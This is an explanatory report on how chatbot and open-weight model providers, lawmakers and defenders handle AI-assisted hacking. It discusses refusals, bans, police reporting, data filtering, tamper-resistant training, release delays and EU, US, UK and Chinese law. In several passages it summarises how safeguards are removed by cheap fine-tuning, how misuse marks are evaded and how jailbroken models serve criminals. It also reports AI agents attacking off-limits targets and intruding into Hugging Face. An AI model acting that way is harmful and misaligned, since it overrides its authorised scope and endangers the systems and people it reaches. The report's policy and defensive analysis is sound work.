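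Many people use a model through a company other than its developer. Cloud firms such as Amazon and Microsoft host models for business customers, app makers build them into products, and routing services pass each request to one of several models. The developer may know these companies well but have little information about their users.

Some sellers of criminal chatbots are also intermediaries between their customers and commercial models. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that one such service, Xanthorox, relied on jailbroken commercial models. Closing the accounts it used would cut off all its customers at once, at least until the seller opened new accounts.

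Anthropic limits what members of its verification programme may pass on to their customers. A security firm needs separate approval to use the relaxed safeguards on client work, and its clients may receive only finished work that its staff have reviewed. Anthropic also accepts applications for some defensive products, provided customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet allow products in which customers write their own prompts. Without these limits, one approved company could give thousands of unvetted people access to the relaxed safeguards.

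Cloud hosting can hinder monitoring. Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet support human review of automated flags, which the programme requires by default. For now, this has led to an awkward result, in which Anthropic offers the programme's relaxed safeguards on Bedrock only to organisations whose data it has agreed not to keep.

Honest users can also get stuck between two companies. In *Cyber blocks*, a discussion on the forum of the programming app Cursor, a user complained that Anthropic's filter blocked most of their prompts. When they applied to Anthropic for verification, it told them to ask Cursor, which didn't offer verification yet. Cursor replied that it was working on this and would start with business teams.

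Users who tire of one chatbot's interruptions can switch to another. The founder of one routing company, which passes customers' requests to different models, told Axios that his customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. A criminal can use the same service to try another model when one refuses. Routing services are well placed to notice this because they handle the requests to every model, but they lose paying customers if they close such accounts.

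### Bans and shared warnings

When OpenAI's staff decide a user has seriously broken the rules, the company closes the account, bans the user's other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal. Google disables accounts and cloud projects, and uses what it learns to improve its classifiers and the model. One Chinese group, which Google calls UNC795, used Gemini several days a week before Google cut off its access. The group's requests had triggered the safety systems, and Gemini had refused to build tools that broke Google's rules.

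Banned users can come back. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, said the company has a system for recognising them, but that it didn't find the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account until after her name became public. OpenAI promised to improve the system. A ban also means the company can no longer follow what the person is planning unless it recognises them when they return.

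Other attackers move to a competitor, or use several models from the start. Each company therefore sees only part of what an attacker does, which OpenAI gives as a reason for publishing its threat reports. Anthropic regularly passes technical indicators, such as the address of an attacker's server or the fingerprint of a malicious file, to other companies and governments. Another company can search its own records for these indicators without reading anyone's conversations.

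A company can detect misuse more easily when it holds several pieces of the evidence. Google's analysts saw a group use Gemini to look for particular people's email accounts, which a salesperson might also do. Soon afterwards, they saw the same group send phishing messages to all of those accounts, in a campaign aimed at Ukraine and the defence sector.

Companies could go further and share a list of banned users, so that someone banned by one would lose access to all, but this would also apply to people banned by mistake. If a company banned everyone still under suspicion after the second check in the table, more than half the people on its list would be honest, and they would have to appeal to several companies instead of one. Mistakes in sharing indicators do less damage. Neither approach stops a banned user from downloading an open-weight model.

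### When companies tell the police

Most public debate about reporting chatbot users to the police concerns violence. OpenAI reports a user when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Its staff investigate further before reporting anyone, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

The rule drew criticism after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. OpenAI's automated system had detected the attacker's account in June 2025. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) reports that the system had flagged her conversations several times and that employees debated whether to tell the Canadian police. According to O'Leary, staff found no credible and imminent planning, so they banned the account without reporting it.

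OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to report an account, and O'Leary says the company would report the same account if it found it today. But she says OpenAI began refining the criteria several months before her letter, which she wrote about two weeks after the shooting. She doesn't say in the letter whether OpenAI rechecked accounts it had already banned. If it didn't, it could have missed accounts that met the new criteria.

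According to Global News (2026), Canada's AI minister complained that OpenAI's promises lacked a detailed plan, and the minister didn't rule out legislation. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet policy clinic, argues that voluntary promises aren't enough and that companies should have enforceable duties.

The argument for reporting sooner is that a mistaken report usually does far less harm than a missed killing. But a mistaken report can still do serious harm. Police may arrive at the home of someone who is frightened or mentally ill, and people who expect to be reported may stop talking about violent thoughts to people or chatbots that could steer them towards help. Even rare mistakes could add up, because ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, according to O'Leary. If it had 500 million and OpenAI wrongly reported only one in a million, the police would receive 500 false reports.

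OpenAI's actual total is lower than that. It made more than 200 reports to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). With 500 million users, that would be about one report per 2.5 million users over three months. Government agencies asked OpenAI for the content of users' data 146 times in the first half of the year, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. In the same six months, the company sent 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material. Software can match known abuse images against a database, but deciding whether someone means to carry out a threat takes judgement.

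OpenAI says its reports are helping to disrupt violent plots, but it hasn't said how many led to arrests or charges. It cited the case of a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He was released with an electronic tag on 13 August after 54 days in custody, so he must have been detained around 20 June, and his case can't be one of the 200 or so that OpenAI reported from July onwards. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. Those replies might show whether he was planning a crime, writing fiction or following the chatbot's lead.

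Anthropic also reports some users to the police. A Florida woman faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026). In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) counts two such reports within six weeks. The other concerned someone in San Francisco who allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. Brinsa objects that Anthropic has published no threshold for either report. Users would have a better idea of what could get them reported if Anthropic published one, but a very exact threshold would also show dangerous people what to leave out of their chats.

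OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026. As Rijo points out, the company will decide which findings are meaningful enough to include, and it hasn't promised to publish the number of bans or of reports to police in each country. The most useful figure would be the share of its reports to police that they considered a real threat after investigating. OpenAI would need to get that information from the police, and even then nobody would know how many dangerous users the company had missed.

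## What can reduce the risk from open-weight models?

Companies' checks on their hosted chatbots don't work on a copy of a model that someone runs privately. A developer who plans to publish weights therefore has to take most precautions before release, by limiting what the model learns and testing how dangerous an altered copy could be. After release, firms that distribute or run the model can still reduce the risk, and so can the people whose computers attackers target.

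### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Refusal training is easy to undo because the model still has the knowledge it was trained to withhold. If a developer removes dangerous material from the data before training, an attacker has to train the model on that material instead of just undoing its refusals.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested data filtering on material related to biological weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered text and others on unfiltered text. A keyword search flagged documents with two or more suspicious terms. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the main training documents. In a milder version, they used a small classifier to let harmless documents back in during the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of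 the computing power used for training.

The filtered models showed much less knowledge of the dangerous topics but did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Each step adjusts the weights once, after a small batch of examples. The filtered models substantially resisted this fine-tuning, whereas protections that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

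Ten thousand steps is still not very many. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost about $100 if each chip rents for $3 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good training text would be the bigger obstacle. The text they used came from a research project whose datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. But once one attacker had done the work, others could download the retrained model.

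Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone supplies. When the researchers put a relevant passage in front of a question, the filtered models answered well. This limitation matters less if the user could have found and understood the passage without the model.

Weaker filtering may achieve very little. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data for its open-weight gpt-oss models and roughly halved several other biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as a similar OpenAI model whose biology data was not halved. A model can presumably learn most of a subject from half the documents.

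The effect of filtering on very large models is also uncertain. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models, but the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has more than 1,500 times as many.

### Why hacking skill is harder to filter out

Thinking Machines, an American company that publishes open-weight models, suggests in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* why filtering training data may work well for biology. Much of the dangerous knowledge consists of specific findings, such as the conditions under which a procedure works. A model learns these from particular documents and can't easily work them out by reasoning, so removing the documents removes the knowledge.

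Hacking depends much more on general programming. To write the account script, a model has to know how an operating system stores user accounts, which any administrator's manual explains. To find a flaw in a program, it has to read code and spot the error, as programmers do when they fix bugs. A developer who filtered all this out would be left with a poor programming assistant. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) uses coding to illustrate this conflict between safety and usefulness. Casper and colleagues list how to separate offensive hacking from defensive security as an open question for filtering.

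Two models from 2026 give some reason to doubt that removing hacking material from training data will keep a model from learning to hack. GLM-5.3's gains in hacking came entirely from post-training, so filtering the pre-training text would not have prevented them. Leaving out the exercises in finding vulnerabilities might not have been enough either, since Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, describes the skill as emerging while the company expanded post-training. Moonshot removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, but the model still attacked test networks about as well as Claude Mythos 5.

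Filtering might work better on narrower material, such as the source code of existing malware. Researchers could test this by repeating the Deep Ignorance experiment with malware instead of biology.

A developer could also make two versions of a model and publish only the weaker one. One method confines the dangerous knowledge to a small part of the weights during training, so the developer can delete that part from the public version. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that this has so far worked only at small scale. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes another method, in which the developer trains a filtered model and then adds the missing material back for trusted users. Adding it back takes fairly few resources for the developer but still takes many for an attacker. Either method would let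 vetted defenders use the full model, but both require the developer to distinguish hacking knowledge from ordinary programming knowledge.

### Training a model to resist changes

Developers can also train a finished model so that later fine-tuning doesn't easily bring back harmful behaviour. Researchers who invent such methods often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When other researchers test them, the best withstand only several hundred, according to Casper and colleagues. Inventors tend to test their methods against the attacks they designed them to resist, while an attacker can try others. The methods that last longer usually make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent.

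O'Brien and colleagues tested one of the stronger methods, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes dangerous material. It kept models from using dangerous information supplied in a prompt, which filtering could not do. But it quickly stopped working after fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text, so a company could remove the protection by accident. Combining it with filtering worked better than either alone, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the dangerous information in a prompt.

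Even much better tamper-resistant training might not deter a serious criminal. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) estimates that removing GLM-5.3's existing safeguards costs about $1,200. Training that made removal ten times as expensive would raise that to about $12,000, which is still much less than many ransom demands.

### Testing an altered copy before release

Before releasing an open-weight model, its developer can alter it as an attacker might and measure the result. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, which it released in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with skilled staff and more than a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its abilities. They then tried to make it as good as possible at biology and, separately,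 at hacking. For hacking, they trained it on 264 security challenges.

The practice barely helped. The altered model did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. It scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be short of "High" capability in cybersecurity. On simulated networks, neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss succeeded without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. Removing refusals made no difference to these results because gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests.

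Training on biology made a larger difference. The altered model still did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. It generally beat the other open-weight models in the comparison, including DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3, but usually by a small margin. OpenAI hadn't given those models the same extra training, so gpt-oss probably added less to what attackers already had than the comparison suggests. The hacking comparison included only OpenAI's models.

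According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI used these results to answer two questions. The first was whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to "High" capability in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. An internal safety group concluded that they could not. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. Another open model already scored about as well on most tests, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

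The study was unusually thorough, but it tested a model that was poor at long tasks. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro can complete attacks that gpt-oss and o3 could not, and hacking practice might help them much more than it helped the model in the study. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach the "High" level.

Comparing each new model with those already available can also understate how much capability grows over many releases, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. If every release is 5% more capable than the last, each step looks small, but the tenth release is 63% more capable than the starting point (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Developers therefore also need a limit that doesn't rise with their competitors' models.

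Thinking Machines ran a similar but less demanding test on its Inkling models in 2026. It trained versions that complied with harmful requests and found that they gave attackers no more help than existing open models. Unlike OpenAI, the company doesn't describe giving these versions extra practice at hacking. It also had four outside organisations test Inkling before release.

Few developers report testing altered copies of their models. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families released between January and October 2025 and found such tests only for gpt-oss. They found mentions of choosing safer training data for six families, and no mention of tamper-resistant training or staged release for any. Some companies may do more than they publish.

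### What Z.ai's two-week delay could achieve

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights for two weeks of further safety testing. Meanwhile, selected security partners could use the model in controlled settings. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, who believed no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for such a delay.

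Once the weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, the partner scheme no longer restricted access to the model. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people changed or used it. The licence does little to help. According to an article on *GLM-5.3* by the Chinese technology site IT Home, it requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model to others as a service.

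A delay can give a company time to discover that it shouldn't release a model. But Z.ai announced the length of its delay before it had finished testing, and it isn't clear what test result would have made it change its plan. A delay can also give a company time to strengthen the model's safeguards. Z.ai said it had added some, but the published model didn't refuse any requests in Irregular's tests.

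The most plausible benefit was a head start for defenders. Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, and its public ledger listed 2,436 flaws in 269 projects. Fixing them all within the two weeks would have required 174 repairs a day, many by volunteers, and users would then have had to install the updates. New software also brings new flaws. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox versions released from 17 September onwards, almost three weeks after the weights.

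In April, Anthropic had already offered some defenders Claude Mythos Preview, which is about as good at exploits as Z.ai's model. Z.ai's delay lengthened those defenders' head start by roughly a tenth. Maintainers without access to Mythos Preview had more to gain from the scans.

Thinking Machines proposes releasing models more slowly, in stages. A developer first gives access to a small group, then to the public under monitoring, and publishes the weights only if the evidence supports it. Before the weights are published, customers can fine-tune the model on the developer's machines. This gives them much of what they want from open weights, while the developer can still watch for misuse and cut off access. Thinking Machines sells such a fine-tuning service, so it has an interest in recommending one. It hasn't yet said what evidence would lead it to withhold a model's weights.

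Tse and colleagues recommend sorting models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers can fully release green models, should restrict or stage the release of yellow ones, and should suspend the release of red ones. They should choose a zone based on what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights, and set stricter limits than for a closed model. This is sensible, since developers can't take back released weights. But the choice also depends on an overall judgement of who might use the model and how well society could cope, so two developers could put the same model in different zones. Z.ai co-wrote the framework, which presents the company's own GLM-5.3 release as an example of good practice, so that example is partly a self-assessment.

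### Firms that share or run the models

Once the weights are public, three kinds of firm can still limit some misuse.

| Firm | What it can usually see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model-sharing site, such as Hugging Face | Uploaded files, their descriptions, uploaders' accounts | Remove a model, require approval for downloads, close an account |
| Cloud firm that rents out hardware | Who is paying and how much computing they use | Check customers' identity, end the rental |
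| Inference provider, which runs models for customers | Requests and answers | Filter them, check identity, close an account |

Casper and colleagues report that model-sharing sites can struggle to find and remove models that break their rules. Labels such as "uncensored" are easy to search for, yet Hugging Face still hosted thousands of models with such labels in July. If the site removed all of these models, uploaders could leave out the labels, and security staff would lose models they use for lawful work. Tse and colleagues add that a model's usage restrictions often disappear when someone uploads a modified version.

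Software can sometimes identify the original model behind an altered copy, even if the uploader has renamed it. Checking all of Hugging Face this way would take millions of comparisons, and current methods can't handle models merged from several others. A hosting site could start with altered copies of the few most capable models, since there should be fewer of these and each removal would matter more.

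Inference providers can do the most, because they see what people ask for, and many users have to go through them because very large models won't run on most people's computers. Providers already rarely offer uncensored models, but that is not enough when an unaltered model such as GLM-5.3 seldom refuses to write an exploit. No provider blocked Epoch AI's work on Firefox. Providers would need classifiers and account checks like those that protect closed models, and would then face the same problem of false alarms. Criminals with enough money could still rent hardware and run the model themselves, and the cloud firm usually wouldn't see what they asked it to do.

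### Marks meant to reveal misuse

Some researchers have tried to make open-weight models add a hidden signal to their harmful output. If someone uses a model modified this way to write a phishing email, an email company that knows the signal can block the message.

Aremu, Baser and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Trigger-Tag Mechanisms for Misuse Detection in Open-Weight LLMs*, used phishing messages to test four methods of marking open-weight models so that misuse can be detected. The marks could provide useful evidence in controlled conditions. The researchers found them entirely ineffective against an attacker who wanted to avoid detection, and some tests detected none of the messages. The researchers had even assumed that every open-weight model carried marks, but a real criminal could choose one without them.

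Tse and colleagues accept that people can remove marks from models, but argue that marks still make anonymous misuse harder and help investigators afterwards. For phishing, the added difficulty seems small. Marks might still help catch careless criminals, as long as nobody treats an unmarked message as safe.

### Patching and defence

A security update protects against anyone who tries to exploit the flaw it fixes, whether they use GLM-5.3, a closed model or no AI at all. AI has made it more urgent to install updates quickly. Suppose attackers need 12 hours to build an attack after a fix becomes public, as GLM-5.3 did in its fastest attack on Firefox. A company that installs the update after 14 days is exposed for 13.5 days, while one that installs it after one day is exposed for 12 hours. Browsers can update themselves, but a hospital can't always restart its machines at short notice, and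 some old devices no longer receive updates.

Updates can't fix flaws that only an attacker has found, so defenders need to try to find them first. Open-weight models can help because defenders can adapt and run them on their own machines. For example, according to Thinking Machines, the team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and repair flaws. But attackers can also adapt these models and run them on their own machines. According to Tse and colleagues, open release lowers the overall risk only if defences spread faster than attackers gain access to better models.

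Many intruders don't need a software flaw. For example, the one whose script Huntress recovered had logged in with stolen credentials. A hardware security key makes a stolen password much less useful, and dividing a network into separate parts limits how far an intruder can get. Security teams also need to watch for alarms. Kimi K3.1 Pro failed in seven of its ten attempts to take over the test network that had antivirus software. On a real network, a security team that noticed one of those failures could have disconnected the attacker before the next attempt.

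## What does the law require, and should open release be restricted?

Criminal law punishes people who break into computer systems, and some newer laws also place duties on the companies that make the models they use. The criminal law is fairly settled, but the rules for developers treat open-weight models inconsistently.

### The person who commits the crime

Breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in the US, the UK and Japan, whether or not a chatbot helped. The three countries differ in how they treat someone who writes malware but never uses it.

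| Country and law | Writing malware | Supplying it to others |
|---|---|---|
| US, Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | No general offence; prosecutors need an attack, an attempt or a conspiracy | Usually charged as conspiracy or as aiding the buyer's crime |
| UK, Computer Misuse Act 1990 | Up to two years in prison if the maker intends it for a computer crime | Up to two years if the supplier intends that use or believes it likely |
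| Japan, Penal Code | Up to three years if it is meant to run on other people's computers against their wishes, without good reason | The same |

Under the American approach, a programmer who never attacks anyone can still be guilty of a crime. In 2018 a federal court sentenced Taylor Huddleston to 33 months in prison for aiding computer intrusions by selling a remote-control program to people he knew would use it to break in.

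None of these offences depends on how the program was written. The man convicted in Tokyo in 2024 had chatbots write his code, and the court treated him as its maker. AI may make some prosecutions easier, because a user who tells a chatbot what a script is for has put his intent in writing, and intent distinguishes an intruder's account script from an administrator's.

The law is harder to apply when people use AI agents. In the penetration-testing experiment by Yu and colleagues, 15 of the 20 people with an AI agent attacked a target that was off limits. Under British law, a person commits the basic hacking offence only if they intend to gain access and know they have no permission. A tester whose agent strays outside the agreed targets may meet neither condition.

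British law also covers anyone who supplies a program "believing that it is likely to be used" for a computer crime. That includes someone who sells a chatbot for writing ransomware. Read literally, the wording might also include a developer who publishes a capable model, since a few of its millions of users will almost certainly misuse it. But a case against the developer of a general-purpose model seems very unlikely, because the Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to consider whether people widely use the program for legitimate purposes.

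### Open-weight models under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, wherever the developer is based, if it offers the model in the EU. Every developer must do four things:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give information to companies that build on the model
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
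- publish a summary of the training material

Developers of open-source models are excused from the first two requirements. To qualify, they must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence with special conditions for very large users doesn't qualify. GLM-5.3's licence has such a condition, so the model may not qualify.

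The Act grants this relief because publishing a model already makes much about it transparent, but transparency doesn't stop anyone from using the model in an attack. The relief ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which in the Act means that its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause harm on a large scale. The developer of such a model must test it, including by attacking it, reduce the risks this reveals, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, although protection against theft achieves little once the weights are public.

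The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is six operations per active parameter per token of training text. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for any one token, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. That gives about 3 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion), less than a third of the threshold. An efficient lab can therefore produce a capable model without triggering the presumption. The Commission can still designate such a model as posing systemic risk, on grounds such as its performance or number of users.

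A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply, and lists offensive hacking among the risks that signatories with the most advanced models must assess. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that the code stresses safeguards and documentation before release, because developers can hardly monitor open-weight models afterwards.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and order a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers work much better on a closed model, because a recall order can't remove copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

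### Washington, London and Beijing

American policy has mostly favoured open weights. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, describes the choice between open and closed release as "fundamentally up to the developer" and tells the government to support open models. An export rule issued in January 2025 had restricted the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

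California has gone further than the federal government. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers of these models must report serious safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law doesn't forbid publishing weights, and its threshold is more than 30 times the estimated training compute of Kimi K2.

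Lawfare cites an Axios report in which a source close to the administration claimed that leading AI labs or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. But the two models the US government restricted in June 2026, Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, were closed. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, the controls applied to all foreign nationals, and complying was so complicated that Anthropic withdrew both products entirely.

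Britain's main public body in this field, the AI Security Institute, is a research organisation, not a regulator. It tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights, but Moonshot decided whether to publish them. Özcan and colleagues expected the government to introduce an AI bill in 2025, but it did not introduce one that year.

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. They deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and exempt research and development that doesn't involve such a service. Publishing weights for others to run therefore seems to fall largely outside these rules.

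### After someone else alters the model

The EU rules leave a gap for models altered by someone other than the original developer, where the previous sections found most of the danger. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training computation. Removing safeguards takes far less. If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens and someone fine-tuned away its refusals with 10 million, the fine-tuning would use about one part in 1.5 million of the original computation, or about 1/500,000 of the threshold.

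The guidelines set the limit there so that small companies can adapt models without taking on heavy duties. But an uploader can therefore remove a model's refusals without taking on any obligations to the Commission. If the original model counts as a systemic risk, its developer must still assess what altered copies might do.

Licences are weak protection. Özcan and colleagues point to reports that Chinese researchers used Meta's models for military purposes, which the licence prohibited.

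A person who is harmed may also be able to sue. The EU's Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and treats a company that substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer. A firm that sells a customised chatbot could therefore be liable if it accidentally removed the safeguards. The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so many hobbyists' uploads would be exempt. It compensates individuals for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost personal data, so a company hit by ransomware would have to rely on other laws.

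No court has settled whether a safeguard that users can easily remove is a defect. The original developer could argue that the model was safe when it was released. The victim could reply that by 2026 every developer knew users would remove the safeguards.

### The argument for restricting release

Publishing weights can't be undone, which makes waiting more valuable than it would be for an ordinary product. Suppose a release has a 90% chance of doing good worth 100 and a 10% chance of doing harm worth 600. Releasing at once has an expected value of 30 (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 600). If the developer instead spends three months finding out whether the release would do good or harm, and publishes only if it would do good, the expected value rises to 81 (0.9 × 90), even if the delay reduces the benefit to 90.

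The calculation assumes that three months of testing would reveal the danger, that the developer would then withhold the weights, and that nobody else publishes an equally capable model in the meantime. If a rival does, the harm happens anyway and the delay achieves much less.

Özcan and colleagues add that the lack of a catastrophe so far is poor evidence of safety, because each new model can do more than the last. They would fully open a model only after credible evidence that its risks can be managed, and would provide intermediate levels of access first. Their report predates the strongest open models by a year, but those models' results on cyber ranges have since strengthened this part of the argument.

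Defenders also need time to prepare. On 22 June 2026 the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, published a joint warning. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) predicts that the most advanced models will transform both attack and defence, and says the timeline is "not years, it is months". The agency heads want organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install updates faster, replace unsupported equipment, tighten access and rehearse their response to break-ins.

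People who favour restriction can cite this to argue that time is needed, but the agency heads don't ask for restrictions or mention open weights in their statement. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concludes that the agencies no longer believe anyone can limit these abilities to well-meaning users. This is an inference, though a natural one, because every measure the agencies recommend would be useful whoever had the models.

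### The argument against

Restrictions in one country don't bind developers in another. The American controls on Fable and Mythos followed a warning that Amazon gave the White House on 12 June 2026. The next day, Z.ai began offering GLM-5.2 to its subscribers (Lambert, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*), and it published the weights the same month. An American ban on open weights would not have applied to GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, the open models that worried evaluators most.

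A government could instead regulate the firms that distribute or run the models. A rule for American hosting sites and cloud companies would cover Chinese models too. It would make the largest models less convenient to misuse, because few criminals own the hardware to run them, but it would not stop someone who downloaded the weights from a site abroad.

Another objection to restricting open release is that it could reduce competition. Free models limit what the leading companies can charge and give customers an alternative if one company changes its terms. The Stimson Center warns that access restrictions can also become a political weapon against particular companies. Saxe argues in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* that strict release rules hold back start-ups and independent researchers who would otherwise build tools for defenders. The evidence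 for the economic benefits of open models is mostly indirect. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight models and relied partly on research into open-source software.

Much of the research on misuse also requires access to the weights. Gupta and colleagues could not have compared models' internal activity in chat and with tools if they had only been able to send the models questions.

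The best-known example of defensive use followed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, when staff used GLM-5.2 to investigate after closed models' safeguards blocked their work. The intruding agent had uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the company's processing system, then stolen credentials and spread through several internal groups of machines over a weekend. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion, and with GLM-5.2 the staff reconstructed it in hours instead of the usual days.

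According to Carrier Management (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents were responsible for the attack, so the attack came from a closed model, while the defenders relied on an open one.

That is a good reason for defenders to have a capable model of their own, but a weaker reason to publish every new model immediately. GLM-5.2 was good enough for the job even though it was not the most capable model available in July. Trusted access could meet some of the same need, though approval can take days.

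### Lambert's claim and the October flaws

Early in October 2026, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Claude Mythos had been released with open weights in April. GLM-5.3 had by then reached a similar level, its weights had been public for more than a month, and he saw little sign of major change. He expected such a release to cause more break-ins, but as "an acceleration" of existing trends rather than a sudden jump. He wrote that predictions of disaster could now be tested against events.

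A wave of serious flaws, which some people called Black October, then emerged in widely used software, including PHP and the code-hosting service GitLab. *Node2Shell* (Claessens, 2026) reports that criminals soon exploited one of them, a critical flaw in the programming platforms Node.js and .NET, after fixes were available. It also reports that the American cybersecurity agency CISA urged users to update at once.

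Lambert returned to his claim on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He largely stands by it but admits "I'm nervous about it". He thinks he should have defined "fine", and that the word understates a costly, industry-wide change in how people maintain software. He also gives more credit to those in AI safety who predicted a period of instability but not a catastrophe. He still doubts that the flaws will bring down public infrastructure, partly because finding a flaw is only one step in an attack.

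Mowshowitz (2026), who worries more about AI, reached a similar view of the damage a day earlier in *AI #192*. He thought little serious harm had followed because security testers and well-meaning hackers carried out most of the important October break-ins. He did not expect this luck to last.

GLM-5.3's quiet first month is a poor test of what would have happened if Mythos Preview had been released openly in April. Selected defenders had been using Mythos Preview for more than four months by the time GLM-5.3's weights appeared on 28 August. An open release in April would have given attackers the same ability on the same day as defenders. The October flaws also show how much there was to find, and attackers with an open Mythos could have looked for those flaws in the spring, before anyone had fixed them.

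However, attackers who have a flaw may not be able to profit from it, and they did have GLM-5.3 through September and October. If open weights alone were enough to cause a disaster, we should have seen some sign of it in those two months. The evidence fits Lambert's "acceleration" for models of that level when they are released after defenders have had a head start, but we can't conclude from it that the head start was unnecessary.

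### More flaws, and a steady share exploited

VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws and whether attackers use them, provides the best figures on what happened next. By 13 November 2026, it had counted 100,222 flaws newly recorded that year, according to Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). A VulnCheck employee credits AI-assisted searching for most of them. The table uses totals from another counter, CVE.ICU, because it has comparable figures for both years. The 2025 figure for exploited flaws comes from Hackread's *The Deadly 1%* (2026).

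| | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded flaws | 48,150 | 97,664 | up 103% |
| Flaws on VulnCheck's exploited list | 884 | 1,363 | up 54% |
| Exploited flaws per 100 recorded | 1.8 | 1.4 | |

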